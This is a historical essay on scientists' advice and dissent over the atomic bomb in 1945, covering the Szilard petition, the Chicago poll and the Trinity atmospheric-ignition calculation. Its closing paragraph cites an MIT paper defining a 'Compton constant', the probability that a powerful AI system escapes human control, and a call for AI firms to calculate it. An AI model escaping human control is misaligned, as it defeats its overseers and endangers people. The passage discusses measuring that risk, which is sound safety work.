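On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The committee had held this position since 1 June, so the Panel's paper can't have caused it. Compton recalled that from the beginning it seemed "a foregone conclusion that the bomb would be used". The advice probably mattered because Stimson could now answer the Chicago scientists' objections with the opinion of the government's own scientific advisers, which removed a reason to reconsider.

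The Panel may have had more effect on the question of telling allies. The committee now reversed the earlier plan to say nothing and recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the weapon at the coming Potsdam conference. Many scientists wanted this, including some who did not support the Franck Report. But Truman only hinted at the bomb's existence, and nobody invited Stalin's suggestions. On 21 June the committee also proposed dropping a promise in the 1943 Quebec Agreement that Britain and the United States would not use the bomb against third parties without each other's consent. The British consented anyway on 4 July, as the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record.

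Historians disagree about whether Truman made a decision that any adviser could have influenced. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think he made a real choice between diplomacy and force. Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the bomb would be used, and Robert Norris describes his decision as one "not to override previous plans". Truman claimed in his memoirs that he made the final decision on where and when to use the bomb. Groves recalled that there was no formal presidential order of the kind later writers imagined.

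Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, goes further and argues that Truman misunderstood the target. In his journal for 25 July, Truman wrote that he had told Stimson to aim at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors", and that the target would be purely military. Most scholars don't think he believed this, but Wellerstein thinks he did. If Wellerstein is right, the Panel's disclaimer left the decision to people with a mandate, but Truman, who had the strongest mandate, did not know that "direct military use" meant destroying a city.

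The Panel's advice had a clearer use after the war. When critics began to question the bombings, Stimson defended them in *Harper's* magazine in 1947 and quoted the Panel's judgment that there was no acceptable alternative. The quotation served as evidence that the government had consulted experts, although the Panel's members had denied any special competence in military problems.

### Ralph Bard's dissent

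*Memorandum by Ralph A. Bard, Undersecretary of the Navy* (Bard, 1945) was the only written dissent by a member of the Interim Committee. On 27 June Bard asked Stimson to give Japan some warning two or three days before the attack. He appealed to America's position as "a great humanitarian nation" and to its people's sense of fair play. He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that after the Potsdam conference American emissaries could meet Japanese representatives on the China coast, explain Russia's position, give some information about atomic power, and pass on any assurances Truman wanted to give about the emperor.

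Bard did not think that anyone in the country, himself included, could usefully estimate the plan's chances of success, and concluded that "the only way to find out is to try it out". The Panel had admitted the same kind of ignorance but still ruled out the alternatives. Bard took ignorance as a reason to test one, which seems the better inference if little could be lost by testing. He was too quick to conclude that there was nothing in particular to lose, since some of the objections raised on 31 May, such as the risk to prisoners, also applied to a warning.

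Bard's guess about Japan was partly right. In mid-July the Americans intercepted messages showing that Tokyo wanted Soviet help to end the war but that its foreign minister rejected unconditional surrender. Historians still dispute whether a promise about the emperor would have been enough to make Japan surrender. Harrison forwarded Bard's memorandum to Stimson on 28 June, but it changed nothing. Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard made his case to Truman in person, but Bernstein notes that Bard later denied this and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. The ultimatum that the Allies issued from Potsdam in late July mentioned neither the atomic bomb nor the emperor.

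### The letter of 17 August

The Panel's next major advice was less deferential. According to the *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945), the committee had agreed on 19 July to ask the Panel how many people and how much money future atomic research would need, so that the committee could balance this work against other sciences. Within days of Japan's surrender, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told Stimson in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* that a technical report was coming but that they had reached more urgent conclusions about national policy.

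The panel's members were convinced that much more powerful weapons were possible, including the "super bomb", later known as the hydrogen bomb. They did not expect any military defense to adequately stop atomic weapons from reaching their targets. They could not promise that America would keep its lead, or that a lead would protect it from "the most terrible destruction". They concluded that the nation's safety could rest only on "making future wars impossible", and not wholly or even mainly on its science and technology. They unanimously urged the government to make whatever international arrangements this required, and invited Stimson to share their views with the American people.

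In June the physicists had answered the government's political and military question while denying any competence in it. The August letter contains no such disclaimer, although the government had asked for a research budget and the physicists volunteered advice on foreign policy. The August advice had a better foundation, though one could accuse them of selective modesty. Physicists are qualified to judge whether a defense against atomic weapons is possible, and if none is, little more reasoning is needed to conclude that more weapons cannot make a country safe. The letter states its technical premises and then its conclusion, so a reader could check the premises without accepting the conclusion, which the June paper had not allowed.

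It had less success, however. Byrnes, by then Secretary of State, told Oppenheimer through Harrison that an international agreement was not practical for the time being and that work on the weapons should continue at full force.

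## The Szilard petition and the scientists who would not sign it

Szilard had met the same attitude in Byrnes about three months earlier. In the spring of 1945 he wrote a memorandum warning that using the bomb might start an arms race with Russia. Truman's appointments secretary sent him to discuss it with Byrnes, then a private citizen in Spartanburg, South Carolina. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard recalls Byrnes telling him that, according to General Groves, Russia had no uranium. Byrnes also asked how anyone could get Congress to fund atomic research without showing results for the two billion dollars already spent. He thought a show of American military might would make Russia more manageable, an idea that left Szilard "completely flabbergasted". The Army objected violently to the trip, and Szilard says Compton set up Franck's committee to calm the uproar.

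By early July Szilard had guessed that a bomb test was close, because the Army had stopped letting the Chicago scientists telephone Los Alamos. He no longer expected to change the government's mind, but he thought scientists could still put their opposition on record. The Franck Report had argued from expediency, and he wanted to object on moral grounds.

### What changed between 3 July and 17 July

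In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, Szilard (1945) told Truman that the "fateful decision" about the bomb was his as Commander-in-Chief. Szilard wrote that the project's scientists had until recently feared a German atomic attack, but that this danger was over. He granted that destroying Japanese cities might be an effective way to fight, but said the signers felt it "could not be justified in the present circumstances". They asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed.

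Szilard's original proposal, dated 3 July, opposed using the bomb, but its middle paragraphs made an exception. If the United States published its surrender terms and Japan still refused them, the country might have to re-examine its position. The closing request left this exception out. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) therefore overstates the proposal when it describes it as a plea to avoid using the bomb at all costs.

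Some colleagues told Szilard that they would sign something milder, so he rewrote the petition. The new version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, moved the exception into the request. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had made the terms to be imposed on Japan "public in detail" and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked him to decide whether to use it in light of the petition and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved".

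Szilard also dropped his objection to bombing cities as such. In the July 3 text, he had called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and said that American planes were attacking Japanese cities with methods the American public had condemned when Germany used them on England. The rewritten petition has neither passage. The objection was the most purely moral part of the petition and probably the part most offensive to officials who had approved the fire raids.

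In their place Szilard added a warning about rival powers holding such weapons without any control. He wrote that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint", and that a country that broke that obligation would find it harder to bring the new forces under control afterward. This is close to the Franck Report's argument about trust, so the moral petition rested partly on expediency.

Rewriting the petition gained Szilard only 11 signatures, for a total of 70, but it may have changed who signed. He had noticed that chemists were "conspicuously absent" from the first list, and when he went to their department to ask why, they told him that the only question was whether using the bomb or fighting on without it would save more lives. He found this disturbing, and says he knew the argument well from Germany. Yet about twenty of the 70 people who signed on 17 July held jobs in chemistry.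 If hardly any chemists had signed on 3 July, some of the original signers must have dropped out.

The chemists had found a real gap in the petition. In both versions Szilard conceded that the war must end quickly and that the bomb might help to end it, but he never estimated how many people would die if America did not use it. He thought that killing the men, women and children of a city raised an issue that such a count would miss, and he had stated that view most plainly in the passages he cut.

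### What the signers left to the President

The signers of 17 July asked Truman for one ruling and for the publication of surrender terms. They left it to him to write the terms, to judge whether Japan had refused them, and to decide what to do next. They did not ask for a demonstration, a civilian evacuation or any mention of the bomb in the warning. Unlike Franck's committee and the Scientific Panel, they never disclaimed competence. They hardly needed to, since by petitioning Truman they had already acknowledged his power to decide.

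These conditions were loose enough that Truman could have claimed to meet most of them. The Allies' ultimatum from Potsdam on 26 July set out surrender terms, including a promise that Japanese soldiers could go home to peaceful lives, and Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed it two days later. The signers could have answered that the terms were not detailed because they left out the emperor. But the closing request in the 3 July version, read literally, would still have ruled out bombing Hiroshima, while the request in the version Szilard sent to Washington arguably did not.

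### The argument about silence

Szilard sent the first version of the petition to colleagues with a covering letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He expected Truman to decide mainly on grounds of expediency, and he thought there were good arguments on both sides that a short petition could not settle. He still thought it important that many scientists go "clearly and unmistakably on record" as morally opposed to using the bomb, however small their chance of affecting events.

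Many people on the project, he wrote, held individual Germans partly guilty for Germany's acts because they had not protested. These accusers rejected the excuse that protest would have been useless, even though protesting would have put the Germans' lives and liberty at risk. The project's scientists risked only the displeasure of the people in charge, so by the same standard they had less excuse for silence.

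The main strength of Szilard's argument is that it holds even if the petition would have changed nothing. Someone who rejects "it would have done no good" as a defence for Germans who did not protest can't easily use it to justify not signing in Chicago. But the argument assumes that using the bomb would be a wrong that demands protest, which the chemists doubted. The comparison therefore gives a reason to sign only to people who already agreed with Szilard on that point.

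Szilard also argued that public ignorance increased the scientists' responsibility, because those who worked on atomic power were "a sample of the population" and they alone could form an opinion. Physicists and chemists who had spent years on the bomb were far from a random sample of Americans, but Szilard claimed only that the few citizens who could speak should do so, since the others could not.

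### Signatures at Oak Ridge

Eugene Wigner, who had signed the petition in Chicago, took it to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Clinton Laboratories worked on plutonium. The microbiologist Howard Gest, who signed there as a young researcher, later went through the originals in the National Archives. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts 67 Oak Ridge signatures under a text different from Szilard's. Its signers spoke of a "special moral obligation" and asked the government to describe and demonstrate the weapon before using it without restriction, so that Japan could consider the consequences of refusing to surrender. This request was closer to the Franck Report than to Szilard's petition.

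Military authorities then stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, saying it implied that the project had a usable bomb. Szilard had faced a similar complaint in Chicago, where the Army accused him of breaching secrecy by disclosing that a bomb existed. He wondered what the Army thought its scientists believed they had been doing. He also pointed out that the Constitution, which naturalized citizens like him were supposed to have learned, protects the right to petition.

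Gest puts the total at about 152 by adding 67 names from Chicago, 67 from Oak Ridge and 18 on another petition dated 13 July. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* gives 155, which is the sum with 70 names from Chicago. Of the seven scientists who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson are among the 70. Szilard recalled that Franck and others agreed with the petition but would sign only if it went to the President through official channels. Szilard agreed to use those channels, but Franck's name is not on the list.

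### Teller's reply

Szilard also hoped for support at Los Alamos, where his friend Edward Teller worked. Teller (1945) explained in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request* that he had thought about Szilard's objections and decided to do nothing. Surviving copies are dated 2 and 4 July, so he refused before Szilard wrote the milder version of the petition.

Teller began by saying that he had no hope of clearing his conscience. The things they were working on were so terrible, he wrote, that "no amount of protesting or fiddling with politics will save our souls". He had joined the work because the problems interested him, and he didn't claim to have acted from duty. If Szilard convinced him that the moral objections were valid, he would quit, but he doubted he would start protesting.

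Szilard had not convinced Teller, who saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon. The more decisive a weapon was, Teller argued, the more surely nations would use it in a real conflict, whatever they had agreed. He thought humanity's slim chance of survival lay in ending war, which meant giving people the facts so that everyone understood that the next war would be fatal. For that purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing".

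What he called his main point was that "the accident that we worked out this dreadful thing" should not give its makers the responsibility of having a voice in how it was used. That responsibility had to pass in the end to the people as a whole, and it could do so only if they knew the facts. He felt entitled to act only to lift the secrecy, at least on the broad issues, and he understood that this would happen as soon as the military situation allowed. He asked Szilard to show the letter to Wigner and Franck, and wanted to hear from all of them whether they thought it a crime to continue the work. He compared the bomb to a ghost that they had just let out of its bottle, and thought he would be wrong to suggest how to tie it back by one toe.

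Teller was right that making a weapon doesn't entitle its makers to decide its use. The Scientific Panel had said much the same in June when it denied that scientists had proprietary rights. But it doesn't follow that scientists should have no voice. Szilard had claimed only the right to petition the President, which scientists shared with all other citizens.

A bigger difficulty is that the public could not take responsibility for the first use of the bomb, because it would learn of the bomb only when one fell. A handful of officials would make that decision, and a scientist who kept quiet left it to them. Teller's principle fitted later decisions about atomic weapons much better than the one Szilard had asked him about. He also did not quite stay out of that one, since he suggested that dropping the bomb in combat might be the best way to educate people.

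Szilard later partly agreed with Teller about secrecy. In his memoir he concedes that keeping the bomb secret while the government worked out a policy would have served no useful purpose, because governments form policy only under pressure and a secret bomb creates none. That is a good reason to tell the public about the bomb, but it doesn't show that a city had to be destroyed to inform them.

### Whether Oppenheimer talked him out of it

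Teller later gave a different explanation. He told the interviewer S. L. Sanger that he had meant to gather signatures at Los Alamos but that Oppenheimer dissuaded him, saying that scientists "have no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind" and knew too little about it. Teller said he was ashamed that Oppenheimer had talked him out of the right intention. Gest thinks Oppenheimer only persuaded Teller not to pass the petition around, and did not ban it from the laboratory as one popular history claims.

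Teller's July 1945 letter to Szilard doesn't mention Oppenheimer, and the reasons in it differ from the ones Teller later attributed to Oppenheimer. Teller remembered Oppenheimer arguing that scientists were ignorant of politics. In the letter, though, Teller didn't claim such ignorance, and he predicted what nations would do with decisive weapons and what would frighten the public into abolishing war.

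Wellerstein (2012), however, reports in *Martian perspectives* that Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy of the letter with a handwritten note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, "at least in the main points". So Teller already knew those views, and a conversation may well have influenced him. He also worked under Oppenheimer and may have wanted to please him. Still, the note suggests more that Teller agreed than that he gave in, and the historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, saw evidence that the two men never disagreed on the matter. Oppenheimer probably strengthened a decision that Teller was comfortable with in 1945 and later regretted.

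In his memoirs, some fifty years later, Teller concluded that Szilard had been right that the bomb's makers bore a special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they did not know enough about politics to have a valid opinion. He now thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the technical details to Truman. Wellerstein finds this provocative because, as far as he can tell, the project put no technical effort into using the bomb without bloodshed. Working out such a plan would have been within the physicists' competence.

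### The poll of the Chicago scientists

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the Met Lab's director, to find out what its scientists thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), he took the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels left out the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted. He dates the ballot to Thursday 18 July, although the 18th was a Wednesday. Either way, the vote came just after the bomb test of 16 July.

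Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They’d Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe* reprints the question, which asked which of five procedures came closest to the voter's own choice for using "any new weapons that may develop" in the war with Japan. These were the options and the votes:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Use the weapon" in whatever way is "from the military point of view most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender", and with "minimum human cost to our armed forces" | 23 | 15% |
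| 2. "Give a military demonstration in Japan", and then a "renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon is employed" | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give "an experimental demonstration in this country, with representatives of Japan present", then "a new opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapons is employed" | 39 | 26% |
| 4. "Withhold military use of the weapons, but make public experimental demonstration of their effectiveness" | 16 | 11% |
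| 5. "Maintain as secret as possible all development of our new weapons", and also "refrain from using them in this war" | 3 | 2% |

Nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". A voter could have taken it to mean exploding a bomb on Japanese soil where it would kill few people, or dropping one on a real military target and then pausing. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves, read it as an attack. He added the 46 percent to the 15 percent and concluded that 61 percent of the scientists favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the 46 percent to the 26 percent who wanted a demonstration in America and reported that 72 percent favored a demonstration first.

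The poll's wording partly supports Nichols. Its other demonstrations are all "experimental", which suggests that the "military" one involved hitting a target. Compton's reaction also supports him. When Compton passed the results on, he said that the most popular choice "coincides with my own preference". A month earlier he had joined the Panel in seeing no acceptable alternative to direct military use, so unless he had changed his mind, he took a military demonstration to be a kind of military use.

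Even on that reading, the majority did not support Washington's plan. The 69 voters wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before "full use", which the Interim Committee had not recommended. Only 15 percent chose to leave the method to the military. On the other reading, most scientists had rejected the plan. The results cannot show which reading the voters meant, because one option covered both sides of the main disagreement. The ballot also had no option for publishing the surrender terms first, which Szilard's signers were requesting that same week.

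### How the petition missed the President

Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House because he suspected that officials would shelve it until the war was over. Franck and the others insisted on official channels, and he gave in, to his regret. On 19 July he handed it to Compton with a note explaining that it dealt only with the moral issue. He wrote that some signers feared that using the bomb now would start an arms race with Russia, while others thought that withholding a demonstration would make other nations distrustful.

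Compton sent the papers to Nichols on 24 July and urged speed. Nichols passed them to Groves the next day and recommended forwarding them to the President, because he thought this would help confine scientists with political ideas to "proper channels". He also assured Groves, based on his reading of the poll, that the papers taken together generally supported the present plans. Groves kept them until 1 August, when a messenger took them to Stimson's office. Gest notes that Stimson had returned from Potsdam but Truman was still in Europe. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put the papers in the secret file.

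R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, explained the decision in a memorandum of May 1946. He wrote that the proper authorities had already settled whether to use the bomb and that scientists had had "adequate opportunity" to express their views through the Scientific Panel. He concluded that sending the petition on would have served no useful purpose, especially since the President was abroad. But the Panel had given its advice a month before the final petition, and had opposed most of what the petitioners wanted.

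The public learned much of this in 1963 from *Look* magazine, after Knebel and Bailey had spent two years getting clearance to read the project's files. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* reported that a few objections had apparently reached Truman, including a letter from O. C. Brewster, who worked on production for the project and wrote that the bomb "must not be permitted to exist on earth". If so, his letter got further than the petition, which had some 150 signatures and was sent through official channels.

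The petition probably would not have changed the outcome. Szilard himself had thought it unlikely to, and Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum. Szilard still blamed himself for how he had submitted the petition. In his satirical story "My Trial as a War Criminal", Russian occupiers of New York try him for Hiroshima and he offers the petition in his defence. The prosecutor has it struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to hand it to the head of the project.

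### Censorship and reprisals

After Hiroshima, Szilard told the Army that he was declassifying the petition himself, and the officer in Chicago raised no objection. Szilard then told the White House that he meant to publish it. Groves's office soon asked him to make it secret again, and Szilard demanded a written reason. The three-page reply was itself stamped "Secret". Its writer assumed that Groves feared readers might conclude that there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work. Szilard complained to Robert Hutchins, who headed the University of Chicago, that the Army's definition of a secret covered anything harmful to the prestige of a government activity. The government did not declassify the petition until July 1957.

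Groves had already begun looking for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July 1945, the date of Szilard's letter telling colleagues they could speak without serious risk, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann, 1945) discusses a meeting between Szilard and Lindemann in Washington two years before. If Szilard had revealed secrets there, Groves could have charged him under the Espionage Act. Lindemann replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" and that he had refused to discuss a technical point because he now worked for the American government. Szilard had mostly worried aloud about an arms race.

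The other signers had less fame to protect them. The National Archives holds two undated lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, on which someone sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often noted when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, the researcher who published the signers' names and job titles, concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the lists show only that someone was keeping track of the signers. The museum says that few signers were able to continue in weapons work, because many could not get security clearance and others objected on moral grounds. It does not say how many the Army forced out and how many left by choice.

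### The fight over the May–Johnson bill

Japan's surrender ended the reason for secrecy, as Teller had expected, but the Army still demanded it. Nichols, in *Warning against loose talk and speculation jeopardizing the future of the nation*, reminded project staff that the Espionage Act still applied. Szilard recalls that the Chicago scientists turned down requests to speak because officials had let them infer that public discussion might upset international negotiations. The physicist Samuel Allison then said publicly that he would give up atomic energy and study the color of butterflies if the secrecy continued. Nichols flew in to ask the scientists to keep quiet and promised that everyone could testify once Congress had a bill.

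The War Department had drafted that bill, named the May–Johnson bill after its sponsors. It would have let serving officers run atomic energy and set heavy penalties for breaches of security. On 9 October 1945 the House Military Affairs Committee heard only supporters and closed its hearings the same day. Compton, who was visiting Chicago, told the staff that the Army had asked them to keep quiet so that the bill could pass without "unnecessary discussions". Szilard stood up and said no bill on atomic energy would pass without discussion if he could help it. He told two newspapers what the Army was doing, without naming himself or Compton, and the *Chicago Sun* put the story on its front page.

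Szilard and the physicist Edward Condon then went to Washington, where Robert Lamb, a labor federation's legislative adviser, told them whom to see. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge organized against the bill, and newspapers took up their case. Scientists at Los Alamos supported the bill, which Szilard attributes to Oppenheimer's influence. The committee's chairman, Andrew May, had to reopen the hearings for a day. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, a younger physicist, testified against the bill, and the War Department sent Compton and Oppenheimer to speak in favor. When a member asked Oppenheimer whether he supported the bill, he answered that Vannevar Bush and James Conant did, and that he had a high regard for both men. Szilard thought the committee took this as a yes, while the physicists in the audience took it as a no.

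The bill never reached the floor of the House. Szilard is the hero of his account, but he admits how much he owed to chance and to Lamb. Some officials also needed no persuading. James Newman, whose White House office was supposed to steer the bill through Congress, disliked it before the physicists arrived, and Truman's adviser Samuel Rosenman had already told the President that the Army wanted to pass it "by number only". The scientists had arguments in July 1945 too, but by October they also had newspapers and allies in Congress, and the decision they wanted to influence had not yet been made.

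Szilard and others tried hard to convince Brien McMahon's special Senate committee that Russia would need no more than five years to build a bomb. Bush, Conant and Compton estimated perhaps fifteen, and Byrnes settled on seven to fifteen. The Soviet test came after four. Szilard blamed the bad estimates on expertise itself, arguing that experts who believe they possess the truth make too little allowance for surprises. His explanation is less convincing because the people who estimated correctly were also experts.

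Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave control of atomic energy to a commission of five civilians, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate. Civilian control was the main thing the scientists had campaigned for. But the act also made data on atomic weapons secret by default and cut off most exchange of information with other countries, even Britain. Franck and Szilard had wanted international control instead.

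## The calculation that the first bomb test would not burn the atmosphere

The Szilard petition asked the President to decide about the bomb. The project's physicists also had to work out whether the first explosion might set the air alight and kill everyone on Earth, and they never consulted the public about this, and perhaps not the President either. They concluded that the explosion could not ignite the air, and on 16 July 1945 they exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert in the Trinity test.

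### The worry of 1942

In 1942 Oppenheimer, Edward Teller and a few other theorists were working on bomb physics at Berkeley. Teller was already thinking about a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make light nuclei fuse, releasing far more energy than splitting heavy ones. In a 1991 interview printed in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, recalled Teller asking what the same heat would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made some nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

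Oppenheimer took the risk that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere to Arthur Compton, then his superior. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton drove him to a lake to talk in secret, and they also discussed the risk from hydrogen in the oceans. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated that the nitrogen reaction was "incredibly unlikely". By Bethe's account, Teller quickly agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he returned.

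### Why the air does not burn

The standard treatment of the physics is a Los Alamos report, LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller finished in August 1946. They reasoned that a fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses, so they compared the energy produced with the energy lost.

Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so two nitrogen nuclei fuse readily only if they collide at very high speed. When they fuse, the fragments fly off and heat the surrounding nuclei and electrons. But hot electrons radiate as they swerve past nuclei, and air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes from the burning region.

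In 1946 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, nuclei reacted whenever they touched, every reaction released the largest plausible amount of energy, and all of that energy stayed where it was released. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor". In a comment that Horgan reprints, Wellerstein explains that the ratio always stayed above 1 but fell to about 1.6 at the most dangerous temperature, which the physicists found a little too low for comfort. At 1.6, the air would still lose 60 percent more energy than it gained. The figure is a margin under pessimistic assumptions, not the probability of a disaster.

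That temperature was over a hundred billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the center of the Sun. The fragments would escape a small fireball before giving up their energy, so according to the paper, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 meters in radius. Even if all the bomb's energy went into the air, this would take the complete fission of some 1,500 metric tons of material, while the Trinity bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. In a bigger fireball, the escaping radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more energy. Physicists call this the inverse Compton effect, named after Arthur Compton, who discovered the original effect.

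They were less confident at the end, where they conceded a "distant possibility" that some "less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. They added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, so they called further work "highly desirable". Wellerstein quotes the passage on his blog, Restricted Data, and suspects that few people who tell the story have read it.

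### Whether the physics was right

In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit, who had organized the physicists' censorship in 1940, to redo the calculation from first principles. Breit's group improved the method and reached essentially the same result.

When the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in 1975, the government asked its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to reply. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported that physicists had by then measured how nitrogen nuclei react and that the results fitted the theory. His laboratory also simulated a 375-megaton explosion in air, with reaction rates set far above the measured ones. The fusion stopped after adding less than 2.5 percent to the bomb's energy. Batzel called ignition of the air or sea "completely impossible". According to Restricted Data, the Livermore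 scientists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood found in 1979 that the oceans could burn if they held twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The physics was right, and the later measurements are better evidence for this than the planet's survival, since nobody would have been left to record the atmosphere burning. It is harder to establish how sure the physicists were in 1945. According to Time, Bethe told a Senate committee after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In the 1970s he wrote that there was "no chance whatever", and in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by then and played down the concern. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, takes a view close to Bethe's and holds that calculations had already ruled out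 Teller's theory.

That is roughly true of the main argument, but it leaves out Teller's remarks. In October 1945 he told Fermi that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein notes that Teller had a motive to exaggerate the Trinity risk, since he was trying to make the hydrogen bomb look safe.

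### Who checked it and who knew

All the checking before July 1945 took place inside the project. After Bethe's first estimate, Konopinski did calculations that Bethe considered much better than his own. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but Wellerstein has seen only references to it. The 1946 paper that people now cite to justify the test dates from thirteen months after it, and Wellerstein cannot say whether the paper follows the same reasoning as the 1943 report.

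Fermi worked on the problem too. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020), quoted by Salisbury CND (2025), a local branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, that Fermi worried extreme heat might produce undiscovered phenomena. No calculation from known physics could rule that out. At Trinity, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. The flash was so long and bright that James Conant, who was watching, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

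Conant's reaction also shows that at least one senior official knew of the question, because he sat on the Interim Committee. According to a reader's comment on Wellerstein's post, Daniel Ellsberg's *The Doomsday Machine* found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the question with civilian authorities. That claim is too broad, because Conant was a civilian, but it may well be true of Stimson and Truman.

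The public learned soon after the war that scientists had considered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. By March 1946, Bethe (1946) referred in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists to "much public discussion" of a chain reaction in the air. The government did not declassify LA-602, the Los Alamos report on the calculation, until February 1973.

### Compton's "three in a million"

The best-known number in the story comes from an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck for *American Weekly* in 1959, but later writers report it differently. Horgan writes that Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds were "slightly less" than one in three million, and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) repeats this version. Nautilus reports that Compton would let the project go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three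 in one million, a condition that the scientists' estimate "allegedly" met. That threshold is nine times higher than the calculated odds in Horgan's version.

The threshold reading fits the physics better. LA-602 compares energy gained with energy lost and gives no probability. Calculating one would have required estimating the chance that the theory or the arithmetic was wrong, which LA-602 does not attempt. Somebody may have given Compton a probability in conversation, but it would have been a rough guess.

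Buck may also have made a loose remark by Compton sound exact. Compton had told the story in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, and the passages that Salisbury CND reproduces contain no number. He wrote that without "a firm and reliable conclusion" that the bombs could not explode the air or the sea, they "must never be made". Bethe thought that Compton had never seen the calculations and that the question still haunted Compton in 1959. Most likely, Compton was describing, fourteen years after the test, the largest risk he would have accepted, and nobody had computed a probability to compare with it.

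### Who could accept the remaining risk

Physics alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, without counting anyone born later. Whether a bomb is worth that risk depends on its purpose. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That was a defensible political judgment, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so the danger he was weighing against the risk had gone.

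Compton, Oppenheimer and Fermi were among the people best qualified to judge whether nitrogen would burn. But by the reasoning of the disclaimer they made as members of the Scientific Panel, they had no special standing to say how much doubt was acceptable.

Bethe would have answered that no doubt remained, so there was no risk for anyone to accept. This is a good defense if he was right to be certain. But the public had no way to know whether he was, and LA-602 still called for more work a year later. Wartime secrecy explains why the physicists could not ask the public, but not any failure to tell Stimson, who knew all about the bomb. He could not have checked the physics, but he could have asked for an independent review or a delay.

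The Nobel-winning physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar complaint in 1946, when the Navy planned to explode a bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but told Bethe that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked "exceedingly weak". He did not really expect the sea to burn, but he feared that people would turn against science if they learned that experts had risked the world on flimsy evidence. His letter reached Groves, but Wellerstein cannot tell whether it changed anything.

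### The "Compton constant" for AI

Engels, Baek and colleagues at MIT (2025) borrowed Compton's name for the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* defines as the probability that a powerful AI system escapes human control. Max Tegmark, a physicist in the group, told The Guardian that companies building superintelligence should have to calculate it. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said. He thought a figure agreed among several companies would create the political will for global safety rules.

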